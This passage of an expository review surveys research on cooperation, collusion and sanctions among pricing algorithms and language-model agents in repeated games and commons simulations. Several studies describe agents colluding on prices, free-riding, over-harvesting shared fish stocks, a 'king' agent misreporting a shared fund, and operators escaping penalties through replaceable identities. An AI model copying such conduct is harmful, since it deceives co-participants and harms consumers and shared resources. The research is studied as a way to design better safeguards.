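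High prices don't require a punishment strategy. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows that programs can reach them by estimating demand with a faulty model and setting the price that looks best. A regulator who looked only for retaliation would miss such cases, and one who saw a price war after a price cut might mistake it for a deliberate threat.

The best evidence from real markets comes from a study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad and colleagues. As *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) recounts, margins rose in local markets with two competitors after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* adds that the increase was gradual, which would fit programs that needed time to learn. This makes it harder to dismiss the simulations as unrealistic, but we can't tell from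 higher margins whether the software punished price cuts. Most of the research concerns markets with two firms, and experiments with people suggest that collusion becomes harder as the number of firms grows.

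## Language models in repeated dilemmas

A language model's training data includes descriptions of the prisoner's dilemma, probably including accounts of Axelrod's tournaments, and the model can play the game without further training. Researchers have tested language models in two ways. Some show a model the history of a match and ask for its next move each round. Others ask it to describe a complete strategy, turn the description into a computer program and have the programs play one another, much as Axelrod did with his entrants.

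Asking a model for each move shows how it reacts to what has just happened, but earlier research found that models can fail to notice even that an opponent is copying their moves. If the model instead writes its strategy as a program, the program keeps track of the moves, people can inspect it before it plays, and a long match requires no further calls to the model. However, a model that writes a sensible strategy might not follow it when choosing moves itself.

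### Models that choose each move

Some language models looked very cooperative in early results. In a 2025 study, Nicoló Fontana and colleagues had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play 100-round matches against opponents that defected at various rates. All three cooperated at least as much as a typical person, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Another 2025 study, by Elif Akata and colleagues, found GPT-4 much less forgiving. If the other player defected once, GPT-4 defected for the rest of the match, as grim trigger does, even if the other player went back to cooperating. All these models are now several generations old.

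In 2025 Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros ran evolutionary tournaments among newer models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They varied the probability that a match would end and collected 32,000 written explanations from the models. According to Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), they found Google's Gemini models aggressive and OpenAI's models cooperative. These descriptions may not hold in other games. Zúñiga Bolívar also cites Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes, who tested older models in a game about giving help and found OpenAI's model less cooperative than Google's and Anthropic's.

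Some models cooperate almost regardless of whom they are playing. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compared five open models with people over 100 rounds, in which constant mutual cooperation earns each player 300 points. People averaged 212 points with a fixed partner and 157 when their partners kept changing. Qwen cooperated every time and scored 300 in both settings. With changing partners, three other models scored 7 to 19 points lower, and the fifth, Phi, scored 71 points higher. The high scores don't show that these models play well, since a player who always cooperates would earn nothing against a constant defector.

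### Written strategies in a Moran process

In Zúñiga Bolívar's own study, from May 2026, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Gemini models (2.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro) each wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for each of three prompts. One prompt described the game in game-theory terms. Another disguised it as a real situation, such as a trade negotiation. The third had the model criticise and rewrite its first attempt. The strategies then played one another in 1,000-round matches with Axelrod's payoffs.

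To see which attitude would take over, Zúñiga Bolívar used a Moran process, a model of evolution in a small population that the statistician Patrick Moran described in 1958. It works like this:

1. Start with twelve players, for example four of each attitude. In each match, a player uses a random strategy from the 25 for its attitude.
2. Let the players play one another and add up their scores.
3. Choose one player to reproduce, with a probability proportional to its score.
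4. Choose one player at random to die, and replace it with a new player that has the parent's attitude.
5. Repeat until all twelve players have the same attitude.

In Axelrod's simulated generations, each program's share changed smoothly, but here an attitude that is doing well can die out by chance. If attitude made no difference to scores, each of the twelve starting players would be equally likely to be the ancestor of the final population. Aggressive players would then take over in 33% of runs that started with four of them and 67% of runs that started with eight.

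Attitude did matter for Claude's strategies from the game-theory prompt. Cooperative strategies averaged 2.98 points a round with one another, aggressive ones averaged only 1.00 with one another, and both averaged 1.89 when they played each other. In a population with four players of each attitude, a cooperative player therefore averages 2.59 points and an aggressive player 1.64, which makes the cooperative player about 1.6 times as likely to reproduce. Aggressive players took over in 2% of the 500 runs. Even with eight aggressive players at the start, a cooperative player averages 2.19 points and an aggressive player 1.32, and aggressive players took over in only 12% of runs.

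Some sets of strategies did worse. When Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote strategies for the disguised game, its cooperative strategies earned 0.99 points against aggressive ones and 2.57 against one another. Among eight aggressive players, a cooperative player averages 1.33 points and an aggressive one 1.43. Aggressive strategies took over in 65% of runs, about as often as expected by chance alone.

The table shows how often aggression took over, averaged across the four models. With noise, each move had a 10% chance of being flipped.

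| Prompt | 4 of 12 aggressive, no noise | 4 of 12 aggressive, noise | 8 of 12 aggressive, no noise | 8 of 12 aggressive, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game theory | 5% | 22% | 24% | 59% |
| Disguised | 15% | 34% | 51% | 69% |
| Rewritten | 19% | 31% | 51% | 65% |
| Luck alone | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |

In balanced populations without noise, cooperation won most often for ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt, and neutrality won most often for the other two. Several of these results were near-ties, because most neutral strategies cooperate almost constantly with cooperative ones and score about the same. Aggression more clearly did badly, never winning more than 27% of runs in these populations.

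Aggressive strategies became the most common winners for three of the twelve combinations when Zúñiga Bolívar added noise, for seven when he started with an aggressive majority, and for all twelve when he did both. Noise seems mainly to remove the advantage that cooperative strategies had rather than to help aggressive ones, since the averages with noise are close to what luck alone would produce.

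GPT-5.4 Mini's cooperative strategies for the game-theory prompt cooperated in every round with one another and in less than 3% of rounds with aggressive strategies, as one would expect of strategies that retaliate. When each player's move has a 10% chance of going wrong, 19% of rounds contain at least one error, so strategies that retaliate readily will often punish partners who meant to cooperate.

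Rewriting made the aggressive strategies more successful but less aggressive. Claude's rewritten versions averaged 2.43 points a round with one another, up from 1.00, so they must have cooperated much of the time. When they started as the majority, they took over the population in 59% of runs, up from 12%, but a population they took over was far better off than one taken over by the original strategies.

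Zúñiga Bolívar describes the overall result as a cooperative bias in the models and suggests that their training may penalise behaviour resembling defection. The evidence for this is weak because the prompts told the models which attitude to adopt, so the study compares strategies but does not show which attitude a model would choose. In 1,000-round matches without noise, tit for tat would also outscore permanent defectors by a wide margin regardless of who wrote the programs.

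Another problem with the comparison between companies is that a model from the same company also converted each description into code, so poor programming could look like a poor strategy. In August, *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) tested four Chinese models and used GPT-5.4 Mini to convert all their strategies. Cooperation was the most common winner for six of twelve combinations, but a different converter raised that to nine, so the exact counts seem to depend on the converter. Aggression still won no more than 23% of runs in any balanced population without noise.

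### From pairs to groups of 64

Written strategies did much worse in large groups. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write selfish and collective strategies for three group games, each lasting 20 rounds. They then simulated 512 users who chose a model and an attitude and tended to copy users with higher scores. In the public goods game, with total earnings on a scale from 0% (the worst possible) to 100% (the best), the population ended up like this:

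| Group size | Users choosing a collective attitude | Total earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% | 65% |
| 64 | 11% | 4% |

Earnings were also much lower in groups of 64 in the other two games, one about preventing a shared disaster and one about a common-pool resource.

Two of the reasons are familiar from human groups. A player gets back half of each contribution in a group of four but only about 3% in a group of 64. Players also see only how many others cooperated, so they can't single out a free rider. Another reason is that a random group of four sometimes consists entirely of players with collective strategies, who then earn a lot and attract imitators, which almost never happens in a group of 64.

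Willis and colleagues reported in the abstract of their February 2026 version that newer models tended to produce worse outcomes than older ones when agents put individual gain first. Zúñiga Bolívar noted an apparent conflict with his own finding that cooperation persists in newer models. A later version of Willis and colleagues' study tests only three recent models and no longer makes this claim in its abstract or conclusions, so the study is weak evidence of a trend. The two sets of results are compatible in any case, because Zúñiga Bolívar studied pairs and Willis and colleagues studied large anonymous groups.

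Most of the models in these studies predate mid-2026, but *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) includes the more recent GPT-5.6 Luna in a group game about a shared risk. In mixed groups, results varied much more with which two models were in the group than with how many players each supplied.

### Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) went back to asking models for each move and compared several ways of making cooperation worthwhile. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without. They instructed each model to maximise its own points.

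The models played the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the returns. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. Both do well if both name $5, but each can gain by naming a slightly lower price than the other.

In single rounds, the recent models nearly always defected, with or without reasoning. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it usually defected too. The models had been told to earn points, and defection earns more in a single prisoner's dilemma, so their choices aren't a sign of hostility.

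The researchers then changed the rules in one of these ways:

- **Repetition.** The same players meet again with probability w = 0.8 after each round and see the last three rounds.
- **Reputation.** Players get new partners every round and see each partner's recent record. In a fuller version, they also see the records of that partner's earlier partners.
- **Mediators.** Players can let a program choose for them, knowing in advance what it will do.
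- **Contracts.** Players can agree to binding payments that depend on what each of them does.

The prisoner's dilemma in *CoopEval* has payoffs of T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. Suppose a mediator cooperates for both players if both use it, but defects for a player who uses it alone. If the other player uses it, using it too earns 2 points and refusing earns at most 1. If a contract makes anyone who defects against a cooperator give the cooperator 2 points, cooperating earns 2 whatever the other player does, and defecting earns 1. The models had to propose their own mediators and contracts and vote on which to use.

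The results combine all four games, on a scale where 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates:

| Rules | All six models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| Single round, no mechanism | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | – |
| Mediators | 0.70 | 1.00 |
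| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Each combination of models, game and rules ran only three times, and the score for repetition has a margin of ±0.14, so it is unclear whether mediators really did better than repetition. The difference between having no mechanism and having repetition, mediators or contracts is much clearer. The experiment also guaranteed that mediators would act as promised and that players would pay what they owed under contracts, an advantage that repetition lacked.

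### Why selection helped and new partners did not

For the last column of that table, Tewolde and colleagues started with equal shares of the six models and let the more successful ones become more common over 1,000 steps. This resembles Axelrod's simulated generations, with language models in place of his programs. With repetition, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B earned the least in the mixed population. As their shares shrank, the other models more often met partners that could sustain cooperation, and every model's earnings rose.

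In single rounds, selection had the opposite effect. GPT-4o lost points by cooperating with models that defected, so selection eliminated it and the little cooperation there had been.

A model can also do well early and then decline, as Harrington's program did in Axelrod's simulation. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B earned the second-highest payoff when all six models were equally common, but the second-lowest by the end.

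Tewolde and colleagues take the gains from selection as a sign that the mechanisms are robust against strong models. That conclusion is a little too strong, because their simulation, like Axelrod's, changed how common the existing players were but introduced no new ones.

Changing partners made cooperation harder because players could no longer rely on their own retaliation. The next partner has to punish a player who cheats, and must first distinguish cheating from justified punishment. The fuller record should help with this, and in theory it can sustain complete cooperation, but the models did slightly worse with it.

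Part of the reason is that the models punished defection without rewarding cooperation. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against players who had defected in the previous round, but they cooperated less with players who had just cooperated than with players who had no record. In the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, all but the Gemini models also defected or undercut the other player in at least half of their opening moves in the reputation condition. Those moves went on their records and gave later partners a reason to defect.

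The models' written reasoning supports the same conclusion. In the reputation condition, they mentioned uncertainty about the other players' intentions in 58% of their decisions and never gave reciprocity as a reason.

### Wording, familiarity and length

How often a model cooperates can depend heavily on details that researchers would expect not to matter. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had models play ten-round matches with Axelrod's payoffs. They told each model that it was a strategic player who wanted to maximise its payoff, formatting this description as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, they cooperated 76 percentage points less with the list than with the paragraph.

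A follow-up in October, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, found almost the same drop, from 98% to 23%. These are the largest differences in cooperation, in percentage points, between versions of a prompt when two copies of a model played each other:

| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
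| Layout of the player's description | 75 | 78 | 36 | 8 |
| Wording of the game | 19 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| Presentation of past rounds | 6 | 3 | 14 | 1 |

Each version had only 30 matches, so some of the smaller differences, including Gemini's 9 and 14, could be due to chance. The effect of layout is too large to be due to chance for every model except DeepSeek, for which it is small but still statistically significant.

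Changing the prompt from a paragraph to a list shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against four fixed strategies and by 75 points against another copy of itself. Retaliation may explain the larger shift, since a prompt that makes both players slightly more likely to defect also gives each of them more defections to retaliate against. Claude and Gemini were also more sensitive to layout when playing against their own copies, but DeepSeek was less sensitive.

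A single cooperation rate is therefore weak evidence about a model unless other prompts produce similar rates. The rankings of individual models in *CoopEval* each come from one standard prompt format, so they are doubtful. The overall effect of its mechanisms is probably more reliable, because it is large and combines six models and four games, but confirming it would require repeating the experiment with different wording.

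Models may also cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma because they recognise it. Tewolde and colleagues found that models did best in that game, and suspected that this was because it is simple or because it appears often in training text. Zúñiga Bolívar's disguised prompt offers a rough test. Without noise, disguising the game raised the average rate of aggressive takeovers from 5% to 15% in balanced populations and from 24% to 51% with an aggressive majority. This fits the idea that models rely partly on textbook strategies when they recognise the game. But the disguise also required models to write a strategy for a story and then translate it back into the game, which may have made the strategies worse.

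Retaliation can work better in longer matches. With Axelrod's payoffs, a permanent defector averages 1.8 points a round against tit for tat over five rounds, 1.4 over ten and barely more than 1 over a thousand. Zúñiga Bolívar's 1,000-round matches therefore made defection look about as bad as it can, while matches in *CoopEval* averaged only five rounds.

Tewolde and colleagues varied w between 0.7 and 0.9 in the prisoner's dilemma and found that it made little difference under repetition. This is not very surprising, because with the payoffs they used, both grim trigger and tit for tat deter cheating once w reaches 0.5. A test with w below 0.5 would better show whether models take the future into account. Under reputation, the models cooperated more when w was lower, though they should have cooperated less if they were weighing future rounds against an immediate gain.

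## Language models under sanctions and shared rules

Language models that share a resource can destroy it as well as cheat one another. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built a simulation called GovSim to test whether they would destroy it. Five agents, all copies of one model, share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch. The program then announces all the catches, and the agents discuss them in ordinary language. The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons, but if the stock falls below 5 tons it never recovers. A run lasts at most twelve months.

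If each agent takes 10 tons in a month, 50 remain and grow back to 100. At 15 tons each, 25 remain, and the next month starts with 50. At 20 tons each, the lake is empty after one month. An agent can therefore catch 120 tons in a year if everyone takes 10 tons a month, or 20 if the group empties the lake in the first month.

Most models of the time emptied it. These results combine the lake with two versions that follow the same arithmetic, one about a pasture and one about a polluted river:

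| Model | Runs that lasted twelve months | Average months survived | Average gain per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 0% | 1.0 | 20.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% | 1.0 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4 | 7% | 3.9 | 31.5 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 40% | 6.6 | 62.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 47% | 6.9 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 9.3 | 66.0 |

Much of the failure seems to come from poor arithmetic rather than greed. When the researchers asked models how much to take without any discussion, none chose a sustainable amount more than 30% of the time, and the models that did better on such questions also kept the resource alive longer. Agents sustained the resource for an average of four more months when each agent's memory included a sentence saying the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. Piatti and colleagues describe this as "what if everybody did that?" moral reasoning. But the sentence also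 states the sustainable limit, so it may have helped simply because the agents no longer had to calculate it.

GovSim builds in several of Ostrom's design principles. Everyone knows who may fish, the users set their own limits, and monitoring is perfect. Among the four most successful models, overuse rose by about 22% when the agents couldn't talk. However, agents had no way to fine anyone, and excuses and rebukes made up only about 1% of their messages.

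van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, largely reproduced these results and also tested newer models. Those trained to reason step by step did better than general models of similar size.

### Choosing whether to have sanctions

Reasoning models did worse in a public goods game. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapted the experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach in which people ended up moving to the group with sanctions. Seven copies of a model play fifteen rounds. Every round, each agent joins a group with or without sanctions and decides how much of its 20 tokens to contribute. The program multiplies each group's pot by 1.6 and shares it equally among the members. In the group with sanctions, an agent can then spend a token to give another member one token or to take three away.

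In this table, free riding means contributing 5 tokens or fewer:

| Players | Average contribution | Chose sanctions | Free riding |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, in the original experiment | 18.3 | 93% by the end | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70% | 30% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% |
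| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% |

The models trained to reason were OpenAI's o1 and o3, which were new at the time. The title *Corrupted by Reasoning* overstates these results, because o3-mini never free-rode at its medium setting, and the figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini at its high setting come from one run each.

Differences between the games may explain the conflict with the fishery results. In GovSim, even a selfish agent can gain by working out that overfishing will leave it with nothing to catch later. In a public goods game with seven members, each token contributed returns only 0.23 tokens to the contributor, so an agent that correctly calculates its immediate gain gives nothing. Better reasoning could therefore increase cooperation in GovSim but reduce it in the public goods game.

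Sanctions probably did not produce much of the cooperation. People in the original experiment punished more often than they rewarded, whereas Llama gave about sixteen rewards for every punishment and GPT-4o hardly ever punished. Preferring rewards is reasonable, because a reward only moves a token from one member to another, while a punishment leaves the group four tokens poorer. But the preference suggests that these models contributed because they were willing to from the start. At its medium setting, o3-mini always chose the group with sanctions and still contributed only about half its tokens.

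The experiment also left out much of what made sanctions work in Ostrom's cases. Agents couldn't talk, so they couldn't agree on a proper contribution. The program gave every agent a new label each round, so nobody could punish repeat offenders more heavily than first offenders.

### Norms that agents vote on

In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) had agents share a fishery without telling them how their actions affected their payoffs. Agents chose how hard to fish, could give up some of their own payoff to punish others, saw how some of the others were doing, and voted on a written norm each round. A run ended when the fish stock collapsed, when the first agent starved, or after 50 rounds. Some groups that started with altruistic norms starved because they caught too little.

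To find out what kept groups going, the researchers removed the voting, the information about other agents' success, or both. Groups with neither lasted 16 rounds on average. Those that could only learn from successful neighbours lasted 18, and those that could only vote lasted 27. This fits Ostrom's principle of collective choice and resembles the human experiments in which agreeing on a limit helped more than fines did. With voting alone, however, GPT-4o's groups lasted 17 rounds, while the other models' groups lasted 32. The researchers did not vary punishment, so the comparison cannot show how much the fines contributed.

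Two small studies looked at metanorms, the rules for punishing people who fail to punish. In *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language*, Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami (2024) had seven GPT-4 agents play a version of Axelrod's norms game, with a discussion after each round in which agents could punish one another. The abstract reports that metanorms emerged. But in the case it describes, nearly all the agents had cheated, and they punished those who punished cheats, on the grounds that they were disrupting order. This is close to the reverse of Axelrod's metanorm, but it fits Boyd and Richerson's argument that punishment can uphold almost any rule, including one that protects cheating.

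Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, assigned strategies to eight agents who split restaurant bills. Some agents ordered expensive meals until someone punished them. Others, called moralists, ordered cheaply and punished both the big spenders and anyone who failed to punish them. After each meal, agents tended to copy strategies that had earned more. When the researchers let the model decide the size of the penalties, the big spenders took over. When they set each punishment to take three or six times as much from its target as from the punisher, moralists and other punishers replaced the big spenders. The study had only six runs of ten rounds, and the researchers call the results preliminary. It shows that a model can follow a metanorm written into its prompts, but it didn't test whether a model would invent one.

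### Greedy outsiders and kings

Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents settle into a norm over three months, then added a fifth with instructions to maximise its own profit. The share of runs that lasted the full year fell from 53% to 33%. In some runs, the others persuaded the newcomer to take less.

*Restitution Over Deterrence*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, found a much faster collapse, with one greedy outsider emptying the fish stock within two or three rounds despite social pressure. Outcomes were 2.7 to 4.3 times better when a majority vote could immediately return the offender's catch to the lake. Expelling the outsider or returning the fish later helped less.

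GovSim's rules suggest why a quick response matters. Suppose four agents take 10 tons each from a full 100-ton lake and an outsider takes 50. The remaining 10 tons double to 20. If the group returns the outsider's catch before the stock doubles, 60 tons remain and the lake is full again the next month. If it expels the outsider but doesn't recover the catch, the others must stop fishing for three months to refill the lake.

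Japanese villages also confiscated what a trespasser had cut, but their small fines were meant for neighbours who would usually obey. Returning the catch works even against an agent that never learns. However, the fish must be recoverable, which is easy in a simulation and much harder in a real fishery, where they may already have been eaten. Two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5, partly restrained the outsider through conversation alone.

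An insider with special powers can do similar damage. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) adapted an experiment by Cox, Ostrom and Walker in which four players draw on a shared fund. GPT-5 preserved the fund in every run when all four agents were equal, and also when a "boss" moved last under the same limit as everyone else, but never when a "king" moved last and could take everything that was left. Across the six models in the main comparison, survival was 77% lower on average with a king than among equals, and 87% lower when the king could also lie about how much money remained. The other agents could not limit or dismiss the king, whereas officials in the villages Ostrom studied answered to the users.

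### Agents that write their own laws

The experimenters chose the sanctions in these studies, but Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let the agents write their own. Five agents share a lake like the one in GovSim, and each needs 7 units of fish a round. An agent that falls short uses its savings and starves when they run out. Agents can propose laws, written as short programs, that limit catches, impose fines, redistribute savings or expel members. The system tests each program on a copy of the game, shows voters a preview of the effects, and keeps enforcing any law that wins a majority.

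Rehm tested eight models, with 40 runs for each combination of lake and rules. The last two columns give the share of runs that lasted all twelve rounds without anyone starving:

| Lake | Sustainable catch per round | Needed per round | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Tight | falls to 32.5 | 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Too small | falls to 28 | 35 | 0.0% | 2.5% |

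When fish were plentiful, laws raised the number of successful runs from 21 to 30. That difference is significant on its own (p = 0.035), but not after correcting for the six comparisons Rehm made (p = 0.211). When fish were scarce, laws made almost no difference. The results therefore only weakly support the collective-choice principle.

The smallest lake could still feed four agents, since 28 is four times 7. Agents often proposed expelling someone, but across all three lakes only 1.6% of the proposals whose preview named someone to expel became law, compared with 35% of catch limits. Many of the proposals were also far too drastic. On the smallest lake, 91 of the 118 that named agents would have expelled at least two, often including the proposal's author, and only one of those 91 passed. Agents facing expulsion voted for such proposals 6% of the time, and those who would have stayed did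 so only 18% of the time.

To find out what put voters off, Rehm varied when one law would expel an agent. 8% of ballots approved the law when the preview showed a named agent leaving at once, compared with 55% when the expulsion would happen only in a later crisis. Voters generally understood the delayed law, since two thirds of them mentioned the expulsion when explaining their votes. Telling voters whom the delayed law would expel reduced approval to 33%. Approval was only 15% when the preview said one agent would leave immediately but didn't name it, so the delay seems to have mattered more than the missing name.

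Törbel's villagers also settled a painful question before anyone knew who would lose, by stacking their timber and then drawing lots. But Ostrom's villages banished people only for the worst offences, whereas the agents facing expulsion in Rehm's lake might have done nothing wrong. When voters read a note saying that expulsion required a documented offence and a prior warning, support for expelling another agent fell by 28 percentage points. It fell by only 10 points when they were told that the expelled agent would not survive.

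Other changes helped more than the power to make laws. On the smallest lake, 27.5% of runs succeeded when the agents started with a shared treasury of 100 units. The treasury could cover the shortage of 7 units a round, which came to 84 over twelve rounds, and ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members. Giving the models more time to reason produced the same success rate, but every successful group lost members. With a single ruler who could pass laws without a vote, 15% of runs succeeded. Mawelle's fishermen had a similar problem, because one beach could not support 108 nets even when they took fair turns.

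### Names, memory and penalties that matter

*Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a 2026 position paper, argues that agents sharing tools and limited resources can run into the same problems of free riding and overuse. It recommends that safety researchers test groups of agents as governed systems. But most of these simulations make governing easy, because an agent usually keeps one name throughout, the program reports its actions, and penalties affect something it needs in the game. Outside a simulation, an agent's operator may be able to replace it in seconds.

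In their 2001 paper *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed disposable names in online communities. Suppose people meet a new partner every round, play with Axelrod's payoffs, and cooperate with anyone whose name has a clean record. A cheat can defect, earn 5 points, and return under a new name, so no one retaliates.

The community can respond by making newcomers pay dues, which means they must cooperate in their first round while established members defect against them. A cheat who changes names after each defection then earns 5 in one round and 0 in the next. A member who keeps the same name and cooperates earns 3 in each. With a probability w of another round, honesty is at least as good if 3 + 3w ≥ 5, or w ≥ 2/3. But honest newcomers also earn 0 in their first round, because nobody can tell them from returning cheats. Friedman and Resnick found that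 a community cannot do much better than this while names are free. They suggested entry fees, or a trusted body that gives each person one name they cannot replace.

Recent proposals for AI agents are meant to make names harder to discard by tying them to someone harder to replace. In 2025 Alan Chan and colleagues described infrastructure that could link an agent's actions to a person or company. The same year, Tobin South and colleagues proposed credentials that record who authorised an agent and what it may do. A group could then hold the operator responsible if it could reach them, but an anonymous company abroad might be almost as easy to replace as the agent.

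Graduated sanctions also need a record of past offences. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) proposes rules for knowledge bases that many agents edit. Its penalties escalate from warnings to limits on an agent's activity, then suspension and finally a ban. When an agent keeps no memory between sessions, the paper treats these penalties mainly as containment, because the agent may not learn from them. That may be too pessimistic, since the system could show the agent its record and the next penalty at the start of each session. The proposal also separates faults from misconduct. An agent that sends duplicate or badly formatted entries because of a bug loses influence until someone repairs it, but the fault does not count towards a ban.

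Sanctions also depend on someone seeing the offence. GovSim reports every catch accurately without agents having to monitor each other, whereas Ostrom's farmers had to watch the canal. In Borah's study, the other agents must rely on a powerful king's account of the fund. GPT-4o preserved the fund in all five runs with an honest king, but in only three when the king could misreport it.

Even with a lasting name, a good memory and reliable monitoring, a penalty deters only if the agent or its operator minds it. On Rehm's smallest lake, agents approved their own expulsion on 91% of ballots when a note stressed their duty to the community, but on only 2.5% when it stressed self-interest. The same penalty could therefore deter one copy of a model and have almost no effect on another. Charging the operator or cutting off access doesn't depend on the agent's attitude, but it again requires knowing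 who the operator is. If a site limits each account to ten edits an hour, for example, an operator with fifty accounts can still make 500.
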